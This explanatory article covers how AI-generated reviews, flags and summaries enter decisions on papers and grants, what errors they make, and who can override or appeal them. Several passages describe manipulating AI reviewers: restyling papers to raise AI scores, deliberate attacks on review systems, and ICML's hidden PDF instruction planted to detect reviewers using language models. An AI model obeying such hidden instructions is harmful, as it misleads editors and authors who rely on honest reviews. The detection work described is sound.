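# Human appeal and override of AI-generated evaluations of scientific research

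## How AI evaluations enter decisions on papers and grants

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers and grant proposals before a journal publishes them, a conference accepts them or a funder pays for them. Most reviewers are volunteers with other jobs, and the number of submissions keeps growing. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, count 6,538 submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026.

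Some journals and conferences ("venues") now also have an AI system read submissions. An AI evaluation is an AI-generated review, score, flag or summary of a paper or proposal, written for the people who decide on it. Most now come from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. How much damage a wrong evaluation can do, and how easily someone can correct it, depends on who receives it and at what point between submission and decision.

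### Who decides what

At a journal, an editor looks at the paper first and may reject it immediately, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise, a handling editor finds two or three reviewers and uses their reports as advice in making a decision or recommending one to an editor-in-chief. Authors invited to revise respond to the reports in a new version. Some journals make part of this process public. TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), whose handling editors are called action editors, makes the reviews public as soon as all of them are in, and the authors also respond publicly.

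Large conferences have more layers of decision-making because they must decide on thousands of papers by a fixed date. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, who read papers and recommended decisions. Its 1,728 area chairs weighed the reviews of each paper, recommended a decision, and explained it in a short text called a meta-review. Another 251 senior area chairs supervised them and discussed borderline cases, and four program chairs made the final decisions. Four people cannot read 24,661 papers, so the recommendation they receive is in practice the decision for most submissions.

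Funders vary more in how they decide, but typically staff check that a proposal is eligible and complete, outside experts review or score it, and a panel of researchers meets to compare and rank the proposals. Officials or a board then approve proposals in ranked order until the money runs out. A proposal can therefore be rejected even if everyone on the panel liked it, and a small change in score can determine whether a proposal near the cutoff is funded.

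### Four roles, and what happens if nobody looks

An AI evaluation can enter the decision process as a screening flag, a triage score, a full review alongside the human reviews, or a summary for the person who decides. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used flags, reviews and summaries at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, but ruled out scores. These roles differ most in what happens to a submission when no one has time to intervene.

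A screening flag marks a possible problem, such as a formatting violation or an author's name left in a paper that should be anonymous. The venue decides what happens if nobody checks the flag. An unchecked false alarm gets the paper rejected if flags trigger desk rejection, but has no effect if they only add a line to a list. AAAI-26 used a list, according to the organisers' own account, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). A second, smaller model read the finished AI reviews and listed possible problems in a spreadsheet, and the organisers read every listed review by hand. They found several papers that revealed their authors through acknowledgements or links to personal websites. Those papers would presumably have continued through review if nobody had opened the spreadsheet. Papers with problems that the model failed to list would presumably have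 continued too.

Triage means sorting submissions, before full review, into those that go forward and those that do not. A funder with thousands of applications and one panel meeting would have an obvious use for an AI score at this stage. But this is also where the default, the outcome if nobody intervenes, is harshest, because a paper or proposal below the cut-off is rejected without being read by an expert who might have noticed the mistake. Mistakes in the other direction are less serious, since a weak paper that scores too well still has to face human reviewers. A venue can reverse the default by requiring a person to confirm each rejection, so that a submission waits or goes forward if nobody does. When it announced its pilot, AAAI (2025) promised that the model would give no numerical ratings and that the conference would not use its output for automated accept or reject decisions.

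A full AI review is filed with the human reviews. Unless someone intervenes, it stays in the file, along with any mistakes, when the submission goes to whoever decides. An AI review without a score cannot reject a submission by itself. It influences the decision through the people who read it, so its effect is much harder to trace than that of a triage score.

Summaries come after the reviewers' discussion, when someone has to decide on the paper. If nobody checks the summary, the decision rests partly on an account of the discussion that may omit a decisive comment. Readers can see a bad criticism in a review, but to notice an omission from a summary they have to go back and read the full discussion, which is the reading that the summary was meant to replace. At AAAI-26, only the senior committee could see the summaries, so authors could not spot omissions either.

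### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26 ran its reviewing from August to November 2025. It received more than 30,000 papers, about double the previous year's number, and 22,977 entered full review. Each of these got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. Biswas and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale field deployment of its kind. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits for its models.

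The software first resampled every PDF to a fixed image resolution and ran it through olmOCR, a text-recognition program, to produce a second version in which equations appear as code and tables keep their layout. The reviewing model, OpenAI's GPT-5, received both versions at every later stage because in early tests with the PDF alone it had misread mathematical notation and tables, which caused errors in its reviews.

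The model then went through the paper several times, each time with separate instructions and with the findings of the earlier rounds in view. One round looked at what the paper calls its "story": the problem, the gap in earlier work that the authors claim to fill, and whether their evidence supports the claim. Another looked at how clearly the paper presents its material. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, a guide it issued with answers to common questions, names three further checks:

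- The technical check covers equations, proofs, algorithms and figures. The model could run Python code to test a piece of mathematics.
- The literature search looks for closely related work on the web and uses it to judge how new the contribution is. The instructions told the model to cite published work only and to disregard preprints.
- The results check covers baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics, again with code available.

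The model used all this to draft a single review with a synopsis, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references. In the self-critique stage, it checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations, then rewrote it. The instructions forbade scores and recommendations throughout.

According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, a member of the senior program committee (SPC) read two human reviews and the AI review in Phase 1 and recommended whether the paper should continue. An area chair then made a recommendation. Papers that continued got more human reviews, an author response and a discussion among the reviewers. After the discussion, SPC members and area chairs received an AI summary of where the reviews agreed and differed, which only they could read. They had the summary, the reviews and the author response when they made their recommendations.

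The phrase "all decisions left to humans" is accurate in that no rating came from a machine. But AI wrote roughly a third of the reviews that a senior program committee (SPC) member saw in Phase 1, and the schedule allowed five days between the deadline for human reviews and the SPC member's recommendation. AAAI had also promised that human experts would review all the AI-generated content. The organisers inspected output from an initial batch of 30% of the papers before they ran the rest, and later read the reviews that the second model had listed. For everything else, the human check was the SPC member reading the review as a normal part of the job. In the organisers' survey, 13.8% of respondents said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

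AAAI is repeating the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system. Reviewers again write their own reviews before they can see the AI review, and AAAI now says the AI reviews play no "formal role" beyond being visible during the discussion. The first rejections in this round were due on 24 September 2026.

### Override, reply and appeal

People can correct a wrong AI evaluation in three ways. A human decision-maker can override it by setting aside all or part of it on their own initiative. An author can reply to it before the decision, in what conferences call a rebuttal. An author can also appeal after the decision by formally asking someone to re-examine that decision.

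Suppose the conversion step garbles a table, and the AI review complains that the paper lacks a comparison that is in the table's last row. An SPC member who opens the PDF, finds the row and disregards the complaint has partly overridden the AI review, without being asked and perhaps without the authors ever knowing. If she misses the row, the authors can point it out in a reply during the response period. AAAI-26 did not update AI reviews in light of replies, so a reply helps only if a human reads it and gives it weight. If the paper is rejected and the decision cites the supposedly missing comparison, the authors can appeal by asking the program chairs to look again, provided the venue accepts appeals.

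At AAAI-26, SPC members and area chairs could see an AI review as soon as the system generated it, so they could override it from then on. Reviewers could attach comments to an AI review that only SPC members and more senior officials could read, and the chairs could then regenerate or exclude the review. Authors could reply only from 7 to 13 October 2025, and only if their paper had reached Phase 2. For a paper rejected in Phase 1, an override was therefore the only possible correction before the decision. The 2027 conference keeps this arrangement, and AAAI says that papers with sufficiently negative reviews are rejected in Phase 1 "without any opportunity for author feedback".

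AAAI's guide includes the question of how authors can formally appeal or rebut an AI evaluation. In its answer, AAAI mentions the rebuttal and the comment field, but no way to appeal after the decision.

### How far venues permit AI evaluation

AAAI is still unusual in running its own AI review. Between 1 and 27 May 2026, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected the AI policies of 63 conferences in AI and natural language processing (NLP) and 48 medical journals for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. They found that two of these 111 leading venues ran an AI review of their own.

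| Policy in May 2026 | AI and NLP conferences (63) | Medical journals (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits reviewers from using AI | 13 | 28 |
| Allows some use | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Runs its own AI review | 1 (AAAI) | 1 (*IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*) |

The 50 venues in the second row do not all accept AI evaluations. The conferences mainly allow help with language. Of the 18 journals, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, and a model can hardly evaluate a manuscript it has not seen. Kim and colleagues studied conferences and a few general-science journals over the 2025–2026 review cycles and likewise found only a small group of venues that ban no particular use and rely on disclosure and accountability. This group includes the machine-learning conferences ICLR 2026 and COLM 2026.

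The table also shows that a venue can run an official AI review and still forbid its reviewers to generate their own. AAAI does both, telling reviewers that they may use tools to improve the wording of a review "but not to generate its content". These rules conflict less than they seem to, because the official review is labeled, and the chairs know which system wrote it and can discard it. If a reviewer takes a review from a chatbot without telling the chairs, they see only the reviewer's name and score on it.

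More venues have turned to AI in peer review since the spring. The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS) closed submissions for its 2027 meeting on 6 October 2026 and plans an AI review of every paper for the first time. The review will cover only factual correctness, such as gaps in proofs or tables that contradict the text, and will not judge novelty or give a score, according to AISTATS's *Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*. Human reviewers will not see it while they write their own reviews. Under the same guidelines, chairs should treat a human reviewer's review as missing if they suspect an LLM wrote it. Kim and colleagues report that TMLR is deploying an AI reviewer to assess whether papers are sound. NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference, is running a randomised experiment in which reviewers who opt in work either unaided or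 with one of two kinds of LLM help. EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, is testing several AI review systems but shows the results only to authors, after the response period, so they cannot affect the decision.

Other venues still restrict AI use in peer review. The *reviewer guidelines* for AAMAS 2027, a conference on autonomous agents with a review deadline in November 2026, prohibit reviewers from using AI to generate substantive review content, evaluations or scores.

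Written policies don't reliably show what reaches the people who decide. ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using LLMs at all and allowed others to use them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for making judgements. In an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted to at least one prohibited use. Not all of this use was evaluation, and people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't. Still, some AI judgements are clearly reaching decision-makers without being labelled as such.

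There is much less evidence on grants. Both of these policy surveys cover conferences and journals but not funders, so they do not show how many funders let an AI system flag, score or summarise proposals.

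## What AI evaluations get wrong and which errors can be checked

Most studies of AI reviews compare them with human reviews. This comparison helps a venue decide whether to use a system, but an author whose paper has been rejected needs to know whether a particular criticism is true.

### How AI reviews compare with human ones

People who read AI reviews mostly like them. After AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, each rating one review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, and the gap was widest (0.67 points) for finding technical errors. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Respondents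 chose to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps partly because the AI review was the only one that didn't score their paper.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with stronger human reviews, taken from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 drafts twice, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review of each draft was better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

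That is the best result for AI reviewing so far, and it contradicts the AAAI respondents' impression that AI reviews contain more errors. An AI did most of the judging, although King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 simply preferred AI prose. A bigger limitation is that these reviews were meant to help authors revise. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, which is the judgement a rejected author would contest.

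Comparisons at individual journals disagree. According to King and Worthington's summary, Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) looked at 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal and had two editors score 77 human and 41 AI reviews without knowing which was which. The AI reviews scored higher on five of seven qualities by the authors' count, though their table shows a sixth difference that passes the same significance threshold. The two studies may have measured different things. The cardiology study used a three-point scale, and the qualities it scored included balance and conclusiveness, which a fluent review can show without identifying any flaw in the paper.

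Someone has to check a criticism against the paper to find out whether it is true. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists who spent 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, then whether it mattered, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

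| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was both wrong and useful more often than the best human reviewer. The models were limited to five criticisms per paper, unlike the human reviewers, which may have led them to focus on serious ones. The AI reviews contained about four criticisms each. At these rates, an average of 0.6 to 0.8 criticisms per review would be incorrect or unclear, so authors would often have something to object to.

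### Whether AI recommendations match decisions

If an AI evaluation includes a recommendation or a score, researchers can also compare it with the venue's decision. In the cardiology study, the AI matched the journal's decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts, and the human majority matched it on 23 of the 32 that had a majority. The AI recommended rejecting 5 of the 20 papers that the journal accepted, and the human majority opposed 2 of 16. These samples are too small to show whether the AI or the human majority matched the journal better. The comparison also favours the humans, because the editors presumably had the human reviews when they decided. A rejection also doesn't prove that a paper was bad. Zancanaro and colleagues note that all 40 manuscripts were eventually published.

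*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) had far more data, from ICLR 2026, where detection software classified 21% of the submitted reviews as AI-generated. Among 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time. For AI scores the figure was 71%, and chance would give 50%. Chairs saw both kinds of review here, though they may have discounted the ones that looked machine-written.

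Models also differ in how harsh they are. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* tested older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts. Each model recommended rejecting 2% of them, while the human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%. In the cardiology study, 41% of the AI reviews recommended rejection. A venue can't assume how harsh its system is without measuring it.

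### Planted errors and false alarms

Comparing reviews with each other cannot reveal a flaw that every reviewer missed. Researchers therefore plant errors in papers and count how many an AI reviewer finds. Biswas and colleagues did this with published papers and found that their multi-stage system caught more of the planted errors than a simple LLM-generated review did. This supports the extra stages, but the comparison did not include human reviewers.

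Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended, and made four copies of each. One copy stayed clean. The other three each received four errors:

- a citation that misstates what the cited work found
- an inconsistent number
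- a mathematical mistake
- a general fault, such as an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper

Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term. Blatant numerical errors might include percentages that add up to more than 100. Each type of error appeared once at each level across the three copies. A language model proposed the edits, and a program checked that each one changed the text and that the paper still compiled. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total. Twelve AI reviewers took part, and three language models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error.

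The table gives the percentage of errors found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second. Skepthical is the authors' own system, which looks up cited papers and checks calculations with code and computer algebra.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
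| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |

AI review has no single accuracy rate, because results vary widely with the model and the prompt. Gemini found about three times as many astrophysics errors with a long, detailed prompt as with a one-sentence prompt. Two small models tuned to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors, even in that field.

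False alarms matter more to an author considering an appeal than missed errors do, because a missed error makes a paper look better than it is, while a false alarm can get a sound paper rejected. Zubeldia and colleagues counted false alarms on the clean copies. They first used a model to pick out the definite claims of error in each review and drop the tentative ones. Because real preprints contain mistakes, a flag on a clean copy could still be right, so the team had to check each one. They used language models to check citation flags against the cited papers, code to test the numbers, computer algebra to test the mathematics, and a vote of three models for the rest. The false-alarm rate is the share of a system's flags that turned out to be clearly false.

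Excluding the two small models, every system was below 9% on astrophysics. On machine learning, six of these nine systems were below 10%, and the other three, all single models on the long prompt, ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical had 2.8% and 4.0%.

These rates are per flag, which makes them easy to misread. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers, so its 2.8% rate means three false alarms, which may have affected one paper or as many as three. A rate per flag can also rise while the number of false alarms falls. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 12 false alarms among 131 flags (9%) with the short prompt and 9 among 69 (13%) with the long one. An author would want to know the chance that a sound paper gets at least one serious false alarm, and a rate per flag does not give it. Nine false alarms across 15 papers could affect more than half of them.

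The type of flag matters even more. Across the leading systems, 30% of mathematics flags on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general flags. Mathematics flags were the least reliable kind, yet a claim that a proof is wrong is among the most damaging criticisms a paper can receive. An editor who sees a mathematics flag in an AI review should have someone check the mathematics before relying on it.

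The exact rates call for some caution because ambiguous flags did not count as false, and Skepthical's own mathematics module determined which mathematics flags were false, both for Skepthical and for competing systems. A human checked the detection verdicts for only one paper and checked none of the false-alarm verdicts. AI judges may also be too lenient. In an automated version of Kim, Yoon and colleagues' own study, an AI judge passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well evidenced. The human scientists had passed 60.0% on nearly the same papers, although the two counts may not have used exactly the same threshold.

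Planted errors can be faulty. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) includes a manual audit of 40 planted errors, which found that 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors. A reviewer that did not flag one of those 2 would be correct but marked as having missed an error.

### Kinds of error

Misreading the paper is the easiest error to prove. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models. The expert who checked this criticism pointed to lines 489–496, which describe a correction for the bias and give its equation. Kim, Yoon and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of AI reviews and found 37 cases where the AI said something was missing that was in the paper. They attribute this to the text, supplements and code exceeding what a model can hold at once, so that it summarises them and loses details. AAAI-26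 respondents also reported misread equations and tables, even though the system used there received every paper in two formats.

False factual claims, including the false mathematics flags, take more work to refute because the evidence against them is outside the text. An author can answer a false mathematics flag with a derivation, but an editor then has to follow the derivation or find someone who can.

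A search is enough to detect an invented reference. King and Worthington found none in their AI reviews, so this once notorious fault may be fading in the best systems. AI reviewers can also use real references unfairly. Nine of the 260 comments concerned AI reviewers that cited evidence published after the manuscript was written, so its authors could not have known about it.

AI reviews often miss flaws. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the study plan) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission. He did not measure false alarms. Authors will hardly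 ever appeal because a review overlooked a flaw in their paper, so editors and human reviewers have to correct these errors. In a ranked competition for funding, a missed flaw in one application can cause another applicant to lose a grant.

More complaints were about poor judgement of importance than about misreading. Of the 260 comments, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms and 46 about demands that were too harsh or out of scope. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper from CERN because outsiders could not reproduce the analysis from the published material. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but said that CERN keeps them internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them. The criticism was accurate but did not justify marking the paper down. Planted-error benchmarks mostly don't test for such cases, and Zubeldia and colleagues explicitly leave out novelty and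 significance because these lack a clear right answer.

Authors can also manipulate an AI evaluation through the text they submit. Baumann and colleagues found that having an AI restyle a paper without changing the science raised its AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AI review systems, including the one it introduces, often fail against deliberate attacks. Because these errors favour the author who causes them, an appeal by that author will not reveal them either.

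### Which errors someone can settle

Whether anyone can prove an evaluation wrong depends partly on what it evaluates. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, drew ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewer guidelines and asked whether a reliable answer to each exists when the venue has to decide.

| Criterion | Reliable answer at decision time? | Reason |
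|---|---|---|
| Complete reporting | Relatively reliable | Omissions are visible in the manuscript |
| Technical correctness | Limited | Deeper errors may surface only later |
| Adequate methods and experiments | Limited | Depends on field standards and expertise |
| Coverage of the literature | Limited | Depends on what the reviewer knows and searches for |
| Reproducibility | Limited | Promised code or data may turn out incomplete |
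| Ethics | Limited | Some problems emerge only after publication |
| Novelty | Unavailable | Depends on framing and on what counts as an advance |
| Significance | Unavailable | Nobody can yet observe the paper's impact |
| Fit with the venue | Unavailable | Depends on contestable expectations |
| Clarity | Unavailable | Depends on the reader's background |

Only the first row comes close to a checklist. If an AI review claims that a paper omits its sample size, and the sample size is on page 4, the author can prove the error. If the review calls the contribution incremental, the author and other experts can disagree without anyone being proved wrong, so an appeal on that point asks for a second opinion. Wang and colleagues conclude that venues should test weighty judgements before letting them count. That procedure is part of the question of who may override an evaluation.

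The table classifies general criteria, but authors contest specific statements in an evaluation. "This is not novel, because an earlier paper already proved the theorem" is a judgement about novelty that rests on a checkable fact. If the earlier paper proved something else, the author can show it, and the editor then has to decide whether any of the objection still stands. Technical correctness is similar. Nobody can certify at decision time that a long proof has no errors, but an author can often show that a particular objection to it is mistaken.

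Catching an error also depends on who checks the evaluation. A particle physicist could have dismissed the CERN criticism at once, while a chair from another field might have found it persuasive. In the *Nature* study, even when two matched experts judged the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time.

### Better reviews and the need for correction

If King and Worthington's result holds in real decisions, better AI reviews should contain fewer wrong claims and lead to fewer justified appeals. Human reviews need correcting too. In the *Nature* study, the lowest-rated human was wrong slightly more often than any of the three models, so replacing a careless human review with an AI one might well help the author.

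However, an average does little to help an author who gets a bad review. AAAI-26 produced 22,977 AI reviews. If 1% of them had contained a false claim serious enough to get a paper rejected, about 230 papers would have been at risk.

AI errors are also more likely to recur. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper and found that criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two humans. The human reviews were about twice as long, which explains some of the gap but not all of it. A human reviewer who misunderstands CERN's publishing customs affects only the few papers they review, but a model with the same misunderstanding may repeat it for every CERN paper a journal receives, and a second AI review may well agree with the first.

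A newer model does not necessarily improve on every measure. On the automated version of the *Nature* study, a larger share of GPT-5.4's criticisms were sound than of GPT-5.2's (93.8% against 88.9%), but GPT-5.4 raised fewer of the valid points that human reviewers had made (26.6% against 32.3%). An upgrade like that would subject fewer authors to unfounded criticism but let more flawed papers through. If models also get better at reading tables and long supplements, they will make fewer of the errors that authors can prove by citing a line number. More of the remaining disputes will then be about field norms and importance, where authors have the least evidence to support an appeal.

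## Who may override an AI evaluation, and at what point

Someone who spots a false claim in an AI evaluation can correct it only if they see the evaluation in time and have the power to discard it. A venue settles both points when it decides how much the AI system may do without human involvement. The main options range from an AI that only advises to one that rejects papers by itself.

| What the AI may do | Who has to act | If a busy editor does nothing | Error most likely to get through |
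|---|---|---|---|
| Only advise | The editor or chair, on every paper | The AI evaluation stays in the file, mistakes included, but decides nothing by itself | A false criticism that sways a human decision |
| Pass a paper forward, but never reject it | The editor, on papers that the AI did not pass | Passed papers go to reviewers, and the others wait or go back to their authors | A weak paper that takes up reviewers' time, or a sound one stuck in revision |
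| Reject once a person confirms | The person who confirms | Flagged papers wait, unless the venue treats silence as agreement | A false rejection that someone approves without really checking |
| Reject alone, if the author agreed beforehand | Nobody | Nothing changes | A false rejection that no person ever sees |

When AI evaluations are only advice, the editor has to check every one, including the good ones, and an overworked editor will check few of them. A confirmation rule requires the editor to check only the papers that the AI marks for rejection, so the editor spends the same hours on the decisions where a mistake does the most damage.

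A rule that requires a person to confirm an AI's flag is weakest when nobody responds. A conference with a fixed decision date can't let a flagged paper wait, so its rules have to state what happens if nobody has confirmed the flag by then. If the paper is removed from consideration, the AI has in effect rejected it without human confirmation.

A venue can also exclude AI evaluation altogether. PLOS, an open-access publisher, gives its editors a template statement that no AI tool evaluated the submission, for use in decision letters.

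### COPE's position

Many journals take their ethical rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. Its most direct discussion of AI decisions, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021), recommends that an editor be directly involved in any AI decision that determines an article's outcome, and that no AI tool accept or reject an article alone. The publisher remains accountable for the decision.

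COPE does not object to using AI to move a paper through the editorial process, but the AI may not reject the paper itself. If software finds a photograph of a recognisable face and no consent form, it may alert the editor, who then decides whether to reject the paper, or it may automatically ask the authors for the form. Of the options in the table, only rejection by the AI alone clearly conflicts with this advice. But "directly involve an editor" is vague, because it covers an editor who clicks "confirm" on a list of forty papers as well as one who reads the paper.

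The document carries a notice that it is not formal COPE policy, and it dates from more than a year before ChatGPT. COPE issued a new Code of Conduct and a set of Core Principles in July 2026, but the code has no separate provision on AI. In an interview with the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, said the omission was deliberate "in a sense". COPE expects its members to handle AI under general principles such as transparency, integrity and accountability, with more detailed guidance where they need it. It feared that any specific reference to AI would be out of date on publication. It has also appointed a vice-chair for AI.

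That is a reasonable way to write a code, but it leaves editors without a rule on whether an AI may reject a paper. A few weeks earlier, *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026), a guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen, had called the whole field a "grey zone" and asked COPE to lead on shared expectations.

### Confirmation before a rejection

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds health research in Spain and Portugal, uses an AI algorithm to find proposals with little chance of a grant and flag them for removal before outside review. Its grants are worth up to €500,000 for a single organisation and €1 million for a consortium. According to *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), the foundation receives 500 to 700 applications a year, and its latest success rate was 6.7%. About 200 outside reviewers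 score the proposals, and roughly 80 proposals reach an interview.

A flag is only a recommendation. Human experts must review each flagged proposal and have "full autonomy to either ratify or revoke" the flag, while unflagged proposals go on to outside review as usual. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues derive this rule partly from European data-protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the news service Science|Business, the system screened out about one in six applications to one call, and two human reviewers checked whether the rejections were fair. At that rate, it would screen out roughly 80 to 120 proposals in a typical year, few enough for a few people to read.

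It is harder to say whether the checkers will catch the mistakes. At a success rate of 6.7%, about 93 of every 100 proposals fail. An algorithm that flagged proposals at random would therefore be right about 93% of the time, and so would a checker who approved every flag without reading any of the proposals. About seven of every 100 proposals flagged at random would have won a grant. A real system should do better than chance, but the checkers still have to find a few good proposals among many weak ones, and they have no way to see from the proposals when they have missed one.

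Science|Business also objects that language models cannot explain why they reached a decision. A chair who reads "the paper lacks a comparison with the strongest baseline" can open the paper and look for the comparison. A flag that amounts to "unlikely to win" contains no claim to check, so anyone considering an override has to judge the proposal from scratch. Such judgements are unsettled. In the foundation's 2020 round, shortlisted proposals moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the outside review and the interview panels. The foundation has since decided to use the system routinely, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that it is exploring some form of redress for removed applicants.

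Confirmation is much easier when a flag concerns a plain fact, as it did at ICML 2026. The flags there concerned reviewers' conduct and were not AI evaluations of papers, but the organisers still had to check a machine's output before punishing anyone. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submission's PDF where a language model would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer would hardly ever write both by accident.

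The software flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. A person then inspected every flagged review to rule out false positives, such as a reviewer who had found the hidden text and reported it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a 0.0001 probability that the method wrongly flagged at least one review by someone under the ban.

Each ICML submission has to name someone who will review other papers in return. ICML rejected the submission if that person had broken the ban. It rejected 497 papers this way, including some that already had a full set of reviews. ICML had warned in its rules that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. Agarwal and colleagues mention no way to appeal.

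The human check here was about as good as such a check can be, because the inspector had one narrow question and could find the answer on the page. But it covered only that question, and Agarwal and colleagues make no judgement about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. A co-author who knew nothing of the violation could hardly dispute the flag and could object only that the penalty was too harsh for them. Inspecting the flagged reviews, however carefully, would not have revealed that objection.

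### Boos's workflow

Boos (2026), in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, proposes a journal workflow in which authors choose how much power the AI has over their own paper. Boos is an independent researcher, and nobody has yet tried the design on real manuscripts. It has five stages:

1. Software strips out hidden text and removes the authors' names and affiliations.
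2. Three language models, running on the journal's own computers, each score the paper from 1 to 5 on methodological rigour, statistical coherence, clarity and citation integrity. A 1 means reject, a 3 borderline and a 5 strong.
3. An automatic gate applies the routing rules to the twelve scores.
4. Three human reviewers assess the papers that passed. They know that the paper passed but don't see the scores, which is meant to limit automation bias.
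5. The editor sees both the AI scores and the human reviews, and decides.

A paper passes the gate if its twelve scores average at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2. By default, a paper that fails goes back to its author with the models' comments, and the AI can never make a rejection final. If the software finds signs of tampering, such as hidden instructions to the models, the paper goes straight to the editor.

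Authors can instead opt in to "AI-authorized rejection". The gate then applies another test before it checks the average. If at least two of the three models score the paper below 3.5 on the same criterion, the journal returns it without a person having read it.

This produces some odd results. Take a paper with these invented scores:

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
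| Methodological rigour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Statistical coherence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Clarity | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Citation integrity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

The 12 scores add up to 56, an average of 4.67. Under the default policy, this paper goes to human reviewers with a nearly perfect score, but under the opt-in policy it is rejected because two models gave it a 3 for clarity, which in Boos's rubric means "understandable with effort". According to Wang and colleagues, clarity is also one of the criteria that have no reliable answer at the time of the decision.

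A much worse paper might get a 1 and two 4s on every criterion, with the 1s spread among the models. It averages 3.0, but no two models give a low score on the same criterion, so the opt-in rule doesn't reject it and the author gets a request for revision.

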